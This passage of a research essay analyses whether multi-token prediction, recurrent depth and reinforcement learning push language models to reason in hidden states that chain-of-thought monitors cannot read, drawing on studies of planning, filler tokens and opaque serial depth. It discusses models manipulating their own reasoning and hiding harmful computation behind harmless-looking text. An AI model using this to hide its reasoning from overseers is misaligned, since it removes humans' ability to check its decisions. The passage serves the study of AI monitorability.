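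The alarm over Astra in September 2026 was also about architecture. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that it began when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built the model with "recurrent depth". Such a model runs the same text through some of its layers more than once before it writes a token, so it can take more serial steps between tokens. Critics feared that this was a first move toward "neuralese", a nickname for machine reasoning that people can't read.

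*Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of their reactions. Greenblatt worried most that developers would keep scaling up the opaque part until models reasoned almost entirely in hidden states. Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, expected this scaling to lead to models that can reason privately for an unlimited time. Both worried about how much serial computation a model can do without text. Multi-token prediction doesn't change that amount, so their warnings don't apply to it.

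Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, hopes to make models easier to monitor by understanding "the interplay of different optimization objectives" and the kinds of computation a model uses when it answers, but doesn't say which objectives. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, includes changed training methods among the possible causes of Astra's lower monitorability, but doesn't say which methods.

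### The case that the model decides before it writes

The argument against lookahead training is a reconstruction. In its strongest form it runs as follows.

1. Training strengthens any internal computation that lowers the loss.
2. With a lookahead objective, the loss is lower if the hidden states already contain later results, including the answer if the objective looks far enough ahead.
3. A lookahead model therefore works out more of a solution before writing it than a next-token model of the same size does.
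4. A result that is already in the hidden states can reach the answer position through attention, without passing through the written words.
5. A model with this second route to the answer will depend less on the written one.
6. So its answers will change less often when someone edits or removes its reasoning.

If this is right, a lookahead model would still write out its steps, because it also trains on next-token prediction, which rewards imitating worked solutions. But those steps would describe a decision the model had already made.

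Reinforcement learning on long outputs might have the same effect over much longer spans of text. The reward comes after the final answer, perhaps thousands of tokens after the question, and it is the same whether the model worked out the answer in writing or had it from the start. If a model that settles on an answer early is less likely to be misled by a mistake in its own writing, it will earn more reward. A length penalty would strengthen this incentive, since a model that needs fewer written steps can use fewer tokens.

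Researchers at Meta and DeepSeek suggested that multi-token prediction leads a model to compute ahead, which gives the first three premises some support. Both teams were explaining why performance might improve, and neither drew a conclusion about whether the written reasoning still matters. Korbak and colleagues warn that written reasoning can look harmless if the harmful part happens in the hidden states, but they don't attribute this to lookahead training.

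The weakest step is the inference that a model with a second route will rely on it. In ordinary training text, the written intermediate result is nearly always correct, while the model's own early estimate is often wrong. If the text is right 99% of the time and the estimate 80%, the text is usually right when the two disagree, so training will push the model to follow it. An editing test creates this kind of disagreement. A lookahead model could therefore hold 126 in its hidden states and still answer 129 after reading the planted 43.

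Reinforcement learning may have the opposite effect, because the model then reads its own steps, including its mistakes. When a hidden estimate disagrees with a written mistake, the estimate is worth using. Evidence about lookahead training on human text may therefore be a poor guide to reinforcement learning, even though both reward a model for what comes later.

### The case that the text stays necessary

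The opposing argument starts from the limits of the transformer. Korbak (2025) defends its core in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the position paper.

1. A transformer has limited serial depth, so a longer chain of steps has to pass through written tokens.
2. Hard problems require longer chains.
3. Lookahead objectives barely move this limit. Multi-token prediction looks only a few tokens ahead, whereas a solution may run to thousands, and the extra heads add almost no serial depth.
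4. Next-token training already rewards some early computation indirectly, so a lookahead objective only strengthens an existing incentive.
5. Reinforcement learning on long outputs rewards answers that the model reached by writing at length, so it teaches the model to write down useful steps and then to use them.
6. On hard problems, answers will therefore depend on the text about as much after lookahead training as before it.

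Korbak defends the first two premises, which also appear in the position paper. There they support what Korbak and colleagues call the externalized reasoning property. This is the claim that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes. The need to use the chain of thought this way follows from the architecture. People can understand the text because models learn from human writing to use words in roughly their usual senses, but nothing in the architecture forces them to keep doing so.

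Korbak also thinks researchers overstate the case against written reasoning by testing models on tasks that don't require it. The complaint is fair, and it explains why the argument's conclusion covers only hard problems.

The remaining premises are reconstructions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives some indirect support to the premise about reinforcement learning, since it found that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor. But a long text can be informative without determining the answer. The premise that lookahead objectives cover only a few tokens holds for multi-token prediction but not for some alternatives, such as predicting a bag-of-words summary of everything that follows.

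Korbak uses "sufficiently difficult" for tasks that a model couldn't complete without a chain of thought, so it is true by definition that a model needs text for them. The claim's importance depends on how many tasks belong to that group and whether training can take some of them out of it. Korbak and colleagues expect the group to shrink as models learn to do more complex reasoning in their hidden states. They add that some dangerous actions may never have belonged to it, because those actions take little reasoning.

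A model with limited serial depth could also learn to make better use of the layers it has. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps that have to be done in order, and a model can do five of them between one written result and the next. It has to write down at least 19 intermediate results before the answer. If lookahead training taught the model to do ten steps at a time, nine would be enough. It still couldn't solve the problem without writing, and editing any of the nine might still change its answer, but an overseer would see less than half as many steps. The argument from architecture can therefore show that some text remains necessary, but not that lookahead training leaves the amount unchanged.

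### The case for capability and architecture

The third answer accepts that models are doing more of their reasoning internally, but gives the objective little of the blame.

1. The better a model predicts text, the more it can work out without writing.
2. A model depends less on written steps when it can solve the problem without them.
3. Architectural changes that add serial depth raise what it can work out internally still further.
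4. Between two models with the same perplexity and the same serial depth, it makes little difference how far ahead the training objective looked.
5. So written reasoning matters less as models improve, and lookahead training is at most a minor cause.

OpenAI's researchers hold a similar view. In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of two indirect measures of monitorability. The first, no-CoT capability, is what a model can do without a chain of thought, and it improved with lower perplexity and also with some changes in architecture. The second, controllability, is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

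Pachocki, who co-wrote the study, had already given three reasons in September for the decline in monitorability. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Only the third reason directly supports the argument. The first two explain how the written reasoning could become less informative while the answer depends on it as much as before.

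Korbak, whose talk is the main source for the argument that models need text to solve hard problems, also belongs here. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Korbak attributes Astra's lower monitorability to "a jump in intelligence", rather than to direct pressure on the chain of thought or to architecture. The two positions are compatible, because a model may need text for every problem above a certain level of difficulty even as that level keeps rising.

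Outside OpenAI, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that improving perplexity reliably increases what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and that architectural improvements can add to this effect.

OpenAI's study found that architecture can matter, but Korbak and Pachocki deny that it explains Astra. Pachocki's evidence is that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's leading model of 2023. The two positions are consistent if recurrent depth could have a large effect but OpenAI used only a little of it. Still, Astra's serial depth could be twice that of GPT-4, which is not obviously a negligible difference.

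Mowshowitz doubts that capability fully explains the fall in Astra's monitorability. The fall was larger than expected from the trend in capabilities, so something else probably changed too. Possible causes include recurrent depth, training methods, accidental pressure on the chain of thought, and training data that now contains many descriptions of how laboratories monitor their models. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't single out lookahead training among these causes.

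Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of capability. When Pachocki proposed it as a shared measure for developers, Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only pretraining and so leaves out at least half of what matters. Scores also vary with the tokenizer and the test texts. If two models have equal perplexity but one has had far more reinforcement learning, a difference in how much they rely on text can't be attributed to pretraining.

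The whole answer depends on a reconstructed premise, that the objective's horizon makes little difference. OpenAI's researchers argue that capability is important, which doesn't by itself make the objective unimportant. There is some reason to think that objectives can matter. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that further training which rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. But that training directly targets the link between text and output, while multi-token prediction affects it only as a side effect, if at all.

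If lookahead objectives are the main cause, developers could stop using them and accept some loss of speed and performance. There is no comparable remedy if the cause is general capability, because that is what developers are trying to increase. This is why Mowshowitz calls a pure capability explanation the worst case and thinks that even OpenAI should hope to be wrong about it.

### Five questions that divide them

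1. Do hidden states prepare for later tokens because of the objective? The case against lookahead training requires that they do so more than under next-token prediction. If ordinary training already produces nearly all of this preparation, or if it comes about as a by-product of predicting the next token, changing the objective will matter little.

2. How much reasoning fits inside the model? All three arguments accept that serial depth sets a limit. They differ on how close current models are to reaching it, and therefore on how many problems could still move from the page into the hidden states.

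3. What does reinforcement learning on long outputs do to the role of the text? It could teach a model to use its written steps or to do without them. Results on the related matter of controllability already conflict. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models had less control over their chains of thought after more of this training, but during Astra's training their control increased.

4. Is the cause the objective or general capability? Only a comparison between models with the same perplexity and serial depth can tell the two apart.

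5. Does an early plan make the text uninformative? A model that has already chosen its answer may still give an accurate account of how it got there. If developers reward only the outcome, as Pachocki points out, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought. But it has no incentive to write them down either, unless it needs the text to act on them.

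## Whether lookahead training makes hidden states prepare later tokens

Next-token prediction already rewards some preparation for later tokens, because the gradient from an error at one position flows back through attention to earlier positions. For example, when a model fails to predict 42 after "17 + 25 =", training also adjusts what the model computes at the token 25.

To separate this reward from the one for predicting the next token, imagine that the model has its own copy of the parameters at each position, with $\theta_i$ the copy at position *i*. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position *j*. Since that prediction can draw on every earlier position, the full gradient is

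$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with *j* = *i* train the computation at a position to predict the next token, and the terms with *j* > *i* train the same computation to help with later predictions. How much preparation an MTP loss can add depends on how much the terms with *j* > *i* already produce.

### Training without the reward for preparation

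Probes can often read tokens beyond the next one from a model's hidden states. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help later, even if this makes the next prediction slightly worse. Under the breadcrumbs account, the computation that best predicts the next token also happens to be useful later. For example, recognizing that a story is about a dog helps a model predict the next word, and the same information helps with many later words even though the model didn't compute it for them.

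To tell pre-caching and breadcrumbs apart, the paper trains models without the terms with *j* > *i*, a method it calls myopic training. Each position can still read the hidden states at earlier positions, but its errors no longer change how the model computes those states. The resulting increase in loss, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching improves predictions beyond what breadcrumbs alone achieve, so a small gap means that breadcrumbs are nearly enough.

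They first built a task in which preparation pays. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually only has to repeat the current one. With probability *p*, it must instead add up a function of the previous ten:

$$y_n = \begin{cases} x_n & \text{with probability } 1-p, \\ \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p. \end{cases}$$

A two-layer model can do this by computing each sine in the first layer as the number arrives, then adding ten stored sines in the second layer when they are needed. Myopic training doesn't reward computing a sine before it is needed, so a myopic model has to compute all ten in a single layer. With *p* = 0.01, the ordinary model's loss (divided by *p*) was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even though about 90% of them are never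 used at that value of *p*.

The gap was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture on 64-token passages. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. They concluded that breadcrumbs explained most of what these small models did.

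They also fine-tuned models from the Pythia series, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that from 70 million upward the gap widened as the models got larger. These models had already gone through ordinary training, so the experiment measures what myopic fine-tuning takes away from a model that may already pre-cache. A large model trained myopically from the start might find other ways to compensate. Even the largest Pythia model tested is tiny by current standards, and the 2024 result for GPT-2 can't be assumed to describe models in use today.

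A multiplication experiment is more relevant to written reasoning. Models had to give the product of two numbers without writing intermediate steps. For a four-digit number times an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. The researchers then trained models on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten places. The extra zeros add no information, but they give the model more positions to compute in. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved to 99% on products of two five-digit numbers, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. Plain next-token training can therefore teach a model to do useful computation in its hidden states at tokens that reveal nothing about that computation.

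### Features that don't help with the next token

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned because it is useful at one position will also run at positions where it isn't. For instance, the layers that learn to add at an equals sign may also add at 25, even if training doesn't reward addition there.

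One of their toy tasks shows why some skills need pre-caching. The model reads random tokens, then has to name the token that most often followed "A". To do this, it must register at each position whether the preceding token was "A", which doesn't help it predict the next random token. Myopic models could not learn the task. The same study found that small models trained on simple children's stories had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. That gap of 0.76 is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, so the importance of pre-caching varies a lot with the model and the text. Probes could read parts of speech about equally well from both kinds of model, but pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracks how far into the story a passage is.

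Rofin and colleagues then turned to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Retraining it would have cost too much, so they worked with the finished model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a hidden state into many separate features, and deleted one feature at a time. For each feature they compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

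$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}},$$

where $d_j$ is how much the predicted distribution for token *j* changes when they delete the feature at position *i*. A high *Q* suggests pre-caching, because the feature mainly serves later tokens. Separately, they trained simple linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single hidden state. If a model looks ahead by pre-caching, these maps should rely most on the features with high *Q*. They relied on them less, at every distance tested.

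This is good evidence that probes can recover later tokens from a model's hidden states even if the model didn't compute anything specifically to predict them. Most of what the maps pick up seems to come from features that also help predict the next token. But pre-caching may still be important, because a pre-cached feature may only become useful once the model combines it with something else. The stored sines and the record of whether the last token was "A" are both features of this kind, and a linear map that predicts a token directly would gain little from either.

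Features related to code and other formal text also had more extreme values of *Q*, in both directions. When the researchers strengthened features with high *Q*, the model wrote more code and punctuation. An average over ordinary text may therefore understate how much a model prepares when it works on mathematics or programs. Because the measurement describes the finished model, it can't show which part of the training signal produced a feature.

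Researchers at Anthropic found a clearer case of a plan in 2025, when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model had features for "rabbit" active before it began the second line, which it then wrote to end in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line differently, so the plan had a causal effect on the text. The finding shows that a deployed model can choose a word well before writing it. However, a rhyme needs only a few words of foresight, and Anthropic doesn't publish its models' training objectives, so it is unclear which objective produced this ability.

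### A planning task that defeats next-token training

Mahajan and colleagues tested their future summaries on the path-star graph, which comes from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). Bachmann and Nagarajan designed it to separate two criticisms of next-token prediction. The familiar one is that small errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains an error about 87% of the time, though a program that checks the text and backtracks could repair such errors. The second criticism, which they argued holds on some tasks, is that the model never learns to predict the right token, so checking its output doesn't help.

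"The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction" attributes models' failure on a path-finding task to teacher forcing, which shows the model the correct earlier nodes during training. The model can then look up each later node, which leaves little training signal for learning to choose the first. The paper calls this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Fine-tuned GPT-2, a smaller version of it trained from scratch, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, all did no better than picking a path at random, even with only two paths of five nodes.

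The route is easy to find backward because only one link leads into each node. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success with "teacherless" training, which removes the cheat by hiding the earlier part of the answer and making the model predict all of it from the question. This method is similar to MTP.

Later work weakened the case against next-token prediction. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, showed that models can learn the task with teacher forcing. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, traced the failure to excess supervision and argued that the task is hard because it is so minimal that a model can't break it into easier parts. In an *FAQ* on the original paper, Nagarajan predicts that next-token training will succeed if the data mix graphs of different complexity, but maintains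 that the cheat still wastes training effort. Real text also varies in complexity, so I take the path-star result as evidence that next-token training can be a slow way to learn foresight, not that it can't teach foresight.

### How two-token training finds the first step

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with MTP. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, a 16-million-parameter model trained on half a million examples reached 100% accuracy when it learned to predict two tokens. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50%, which is chance. Mahajan and colleagues got a worse result with MTP, though on longer paths.

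The paper also works out what the successful model does. Suppose the prompt lists the links 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, followed by the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The right path is 3, 6, 0, so the model must write 6. In a simplified two-layer model, the solution has two stages:

1. The first layer looks one place back. At the start node, this brings in the goal, 0. At the 0 in the link 6→0, it brings in the 6.
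2. The second layer searches the list of links for the goal, finds the 0 in 6→0, and retrieves the 6 that the first layer put there.

Huang and colleagues call this reverse reasoning, because the model begins from the goal. Both objectives allow this solution, but the model learns it only with two-token training. The extra head predicts the token after 6, which is the goal, and the goal always comes one place before the start node in the prompt. Since this head reads from the first layer, its loss directly trains that layer to attend one place back. The next-token loss reaches the first layer only through the second, which averages over all positions at the start of training. The 6 never comes just before the start node, so this loss trains the first layer to attend elsewhere. The proof covers only the simplified model, but an ordinary eight-layer transformer developed the same attention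 pattern on graphs with five paths.

The token that MTP's extra head predicts here was already in the prompt, so predicting it takes no calculation. The model learned where to find that token, then used what it had learned to choose its next token. MTP's advantage therefore comes from more than rewarding the model for having a later result early. Lookahead training can increase hidden planning even when the lookahead prediction is trivial.

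The cheat doesn't explain all of the difference either. Huang and colleagues tested trees that branch at every step, where the previous node no longer determines the next. Next-token training learned these with enough data, but MTP still did better in most settings, especially with little data or small models. They also tried two harder puzzles. In Countdown, the model must reach a target from given numbers, such as making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 with (97 − 40) ÷ (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it must choose true or false for each variable so that a list of logical conditions all hold.

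| Tokens predicted in training | Countdown accuracy | 3-SAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (next-token) | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 6 | 63.2% | 82.0% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The gain on 3-SAT is very large and mostly increases with the horizon, while the gain on Countdown is under five percentage points. In both puzzles the model has to start writing the solution without first reasoning in text, so these results measure no-CoT capability, in small models each trained on one kind of puzzle. They support the premise that lookahead training can get a model to work out more before it writes, but they don't show how the same model would treat written reasoning.

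### Smaller effects on other tasks

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) examined models' hidden states in *Internal Planning in Language Models* and found much less difference between the objectives. They trained models with the GPT-3 Small design (about 125 million parameters) on an artificial grammar and on path-finding. They compressed the prompt's hidden states into a short code, did the same for the final hidden state behind each generated token, and measured the mutual information between the two codes. If the prompt's code carries information about a token several places ahead, the model has probably already done some of the computation for that token.

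How far ahead this information reached depended mainly on the task. In the grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what can come next, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, and MTP slowed the decline only slightly. In path-finding, it stayed high along the whole path under both objectives, so next-token training also produced preparation when the task required it. On short paths, the hidden states over the prompt held more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, which would make sense if the model works backward from the goal.

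MTP did improve accuracy on the longer paths. With six nodes, the next-token model found a correct path 60% of the time and the MTP model 85%. With four nodes, the figures were 92% and 88%, a difference within the variation between runs. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy, so the researchers could check whether the hidden states also held information about the correct path that the model didn't take. The hidden states held more information about that path than about the decoy, but neither training objective consistently produced the higher ratio between the two. With four nodes, the ratio was 7.6 for next-token training and 6.3 for MTP. With six nodes, it was 1.5 and 1.8.

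Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report no consistent internal difference between the objectives, but their method would miss some differences. They divide the information about each later token by the largest value along the sequence, so the curves show how preparation is spread over the tokens but not how much there is. A model that prepared twice as much for every token would have the same curve. The codes also discard most of the detail in the hidden states.

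Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested a different skill: finding routes between new pairs of nodes after training on example routes through one fixed map of 100 nodes. If the examples include routes from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C, a next-token model often fails to combine them. With two-token training, the extra layer learns which nodes are directly linked. Its errors then update the rest of the model, which learns that if a node can reach the goal, so can any node that links directly to it.

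The gains were modest. On pairs that required the model to go two links before reaching any node that training had connected with the goal, a one-layer model scored 63.8% with next-token training, 66.4% with Meta's parallel heads and 67.8% with DeepSeek's sequential module. With three parallel heads, the score dropped to 62.2%. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, Meta's version did worse than next-token training with every amount of data tested, and DeepSeek's did better. With the most data, Meta's version scored 76.3%, next-token training 77.9% and DeepSeek's version 80.2%.

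The benefit of two-token training depended on model capacity, as it had for Gloeckle and colleagues. On maps of 300 nodes, two-token training scored 50.1% against 56.2% for next-token training when the hidden states had 120 numbers, but 57.5% against 55.9% when they had 320. The map also never changed, so the model could store what it learned about reachability in its parameters instead of working out a new problem while reading the question. An MTP model could therefore score higher because it knows more of the map, without having learned to reason further ahead.

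### Hidden states that merge, and illegal shortcuts

The most direct evidence that MTP changes hidden states comes from *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), a follow-up by the same group. Zhong, Liao and colleagues trained six-layer models to navigate random graphs of 100 nodes. They looked for pairs of points where the next token differed but a later token was the same. If the model prepares for the later token, the two hidden states should be similar.

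With next-token training, pairs of hidden states that shared the token two places ahead were only 0.03 more similar than random pairs, on a scale where identical directions score 1. Two-token training raised this difference to 0.21. When the shared token was four places ahead, the difference was 0.04 with next-token training, 0.06 with two-token training and 0.17 with four-token training. Hidden states therefore mostly prepared for tokens only about as far ahead as the training objective covered. This counts against the argument that MTP leads models to settle their answers before reasoning, because the answer usually comes much further ahead than that.

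Merging can also teach the model links that don't exist. For example, in the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, both C and D lead to E, so an error in predicting E from A strengthens the model's tendency to go from A to D as well as from A to C, even though no link runs from A to D. Zhong and colleagues call such moves illegal shortcuts. As the number of predicted tokens rose from one to four, the average probability of a particular illegal shortcut rose from 0.0027% to 0.0104%, and the total probability of all legal moves fell from 99.5% to 98.5%. On graphs modelled on city streets, the total for legal moves fell from 99.8% to 98.9%.

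The researchers measured the chance that the model writes a wrong move, which a reader with a map could spot, so these shortcuts don't show that the model is skipping steps in its head. The increase in wrong moves is small and doesn't always hurt overall performance. In a test with real taxi routes in Manhattan, a twelve-layer model produced valid routes 99.3% of the time with next-token training and 99.7% with four-token training. With four-token training, a probe could also read the model's current location from its hidden states more accurately (96.4%, up from 92.6%), but the model was less precise at telling apart situations that differed in location or destination.

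Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by also training each lookahead prediction to match the hidden state that the model reaches later, after it has seen the intervening tokens. With four tokens, this brought the probability of legal moves back up to 99.0%. Like NextLat, the method ties lookahead to the model's own later states. If developers adopt such methods, results from experiments on standard MTP may not apply well to their models.

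### The missing test of dependence

All of these comparisons measure planning by looking at whether a model gets the first step right, what its hidden states contain, or how it navigates a map. A search in December 2026 found no study that varies the prediction horizon and then measures how much the model's answers depend on its written reasoning, though it may have missed one.

Results about planning don't show how much a model's later steps depend on the text it has already written. A model that has learned to solve path-star graphs through MTP picks the first node by working back from the goal, which the next-token model can't do. But looking up the next link still predicts the later nodes perfectly in training, where the earlier nodes are always correct. If we replaced the model's first node with one on the wrong path, it might follow that path to the end, as the next-token model would.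 Its later steps would then depend just as much on the text, even though it had planned more. It might instead return to the right path, if it had kept the plan and learned to rely on it over the text. Accuracy on unedited problems doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) comes closest to the right measurement, but it compares models that differ in size and post-training, rather than in how far ahead they were trained to predict. In its task, every intermediate state has one correct value. The researchers edit one step in a model's own reasoning and count how often the rest of the reasoning and the answer follow the false value. They found that larger models followed their written steps more.

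This method would be difficult to use for comparing objectives. Even the capable models scored no better than chance on the task without written reasoning, so it tests dependence on that reasoning only where a model needs it. A lookahead model might pass the test and still bypass its written reasoning on easier problems. The task was also too difficult for the pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model, with 1 and 7 billion parameters and up to 4 trillion tokens of training. Most of the models in the planning experiments are far smaller than these.

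## How much reasoning fits inside the model without text

Any reasoning that lookahead training moves out of the text has to fit into the hidden states. The number of layers limits how much can fit there, but current models seem to use only part of what that limit allows.

### Sixty layers and a thousand tokens

In a transformer with 60 layers, layer 1 works from the tokens, layer 2 from the output of layer 1, and so on, so a hidden state in the top layer is the result of at most 60 sequential steps. Reading more text doesn't add steps to this chain, because the model processes all the positions in parallel, one layer at a time. A 10,000-token question only increases the total amount of computation, to 600,000 layer computations, 60 at each position.

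Only a written token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Once a 60-layer model has written an intermediate result, such as 42, another 60 layer steps can build on it. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore allows a chain of up to 1,000 × 60 = 60,000 layer steps. Real reasoning uses far fewer, since many tokens are words like "the" that no later step depends on.

A layer is an imprecise unit, because some designs do more in one layer than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts elementary operations, each with at most two numbers as input. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes a chain of 10 such operations, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 500 sums in pairs, and so on. A model's opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations between one readable token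 and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the paper calculates an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* for a text of *T* tokens, so doubling the length of the text raises the bound by only 20 operations.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure but allow more general operations and tighter packing. They get 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490, so the absolute numbers mean little and only comparisons under one set of rules are informative. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, hidden states of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, their rule of thumb is

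$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\bigr).$$

With *d* = 8,192 and *S* = 131,072, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and 60 layers contribute 5,160.

By this formula, MTP's extra prediction heads barely change the available depth. With four of Meta's parallel heads, a 60-layer model has 57 layers between its input and any prediction, so its depth falls to about 4,900. DeepSeek's one-layer module adds 86 steps, or less than 2%.

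### What the formal results rule out

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens. The problems it can solve therefore depend on how many tokens it may write relative to the length *n* of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
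|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory (logarithmic in *n*) |
| About *n* | Among others, any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when their gates can count and their size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. It includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers. If standard conjectures of complexity theory hold, it excludes following a machine through an arbitrary series of states and deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without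 a chain of thought inside TC⁰. The proofs about what written steps add assume small changes to the standard transformer design, such as more flexible normalization.

These theorems describe what happens as problems grow while the model stays the same size. They show that a fixed transformer must fail at some problem length, but a 60-layer model might still handle every length that comes up in practice.

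He, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of result to trained models in *Ceiling of a Task*. They prove that if a transformer's reasoning is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the reasoning's content, the transformer can do no better than the best circuit of fixed depth. The proof holds however the transformer was trained, so it covers every lookahead objective that doesn't change the architecture.

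The test problem amounts to following an object through a series of rotations, with 60 possible final orientations. Small models that learned to write down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When filler or random tokens replaced that writing, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

Models that had learned to work without writing could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight before losing track. They could follow more rotations than they had layers because a model can combine the first rotation with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and then combine the results. Seven rounds of this are enough for 128 rotations. The number of steps a person would write down for a problem is therefore a poor guide to the number a transformer has to take in sequence.

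### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, work like the pause tokens in the MTP experiments. They give the model more positions to compute in but no more layers. In the 60-layer example, 300 dots add 18,000 layer computations, but the longest chain of sequential layer computations is still 60. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers of fixed depth with a polynomial amount of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) finds that the power of such models depends mainly on depth and numerical precision, and that widening the hidden states hardly matters.

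Until recently, filler tokens such as dots did little for language models. Lanham and colleagues saw no gain from them in 2023. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only if their training included solutions that split into parallel parts. Greenblatt then found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that newer models benefit without special training. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved 45% of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when filler came before the answer.

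*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines how two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, use filler dots. On short systems of equations in which each value depended on the one before, the dots raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek-V3 gained only three percentage points on sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The researchers also read intermediate values from the hidden states. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned in words, each value appeared there just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in order from lower layers to higher ones, as they do when the model answers at once, but were spread over many positions. Copying the hidden states at the dots from one problem into another often changed the answer, so the model was using them.

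This looks like a single forward pass with more room to work in, as the theory predicts. It also means the model wasn't fully using its layers before, since a chain of about five values is far below the limit of a 61-layer model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with MTP, but there is no version trained without it to compare, so the result doesn't show whether MTP helped.

### Three minutes without writing

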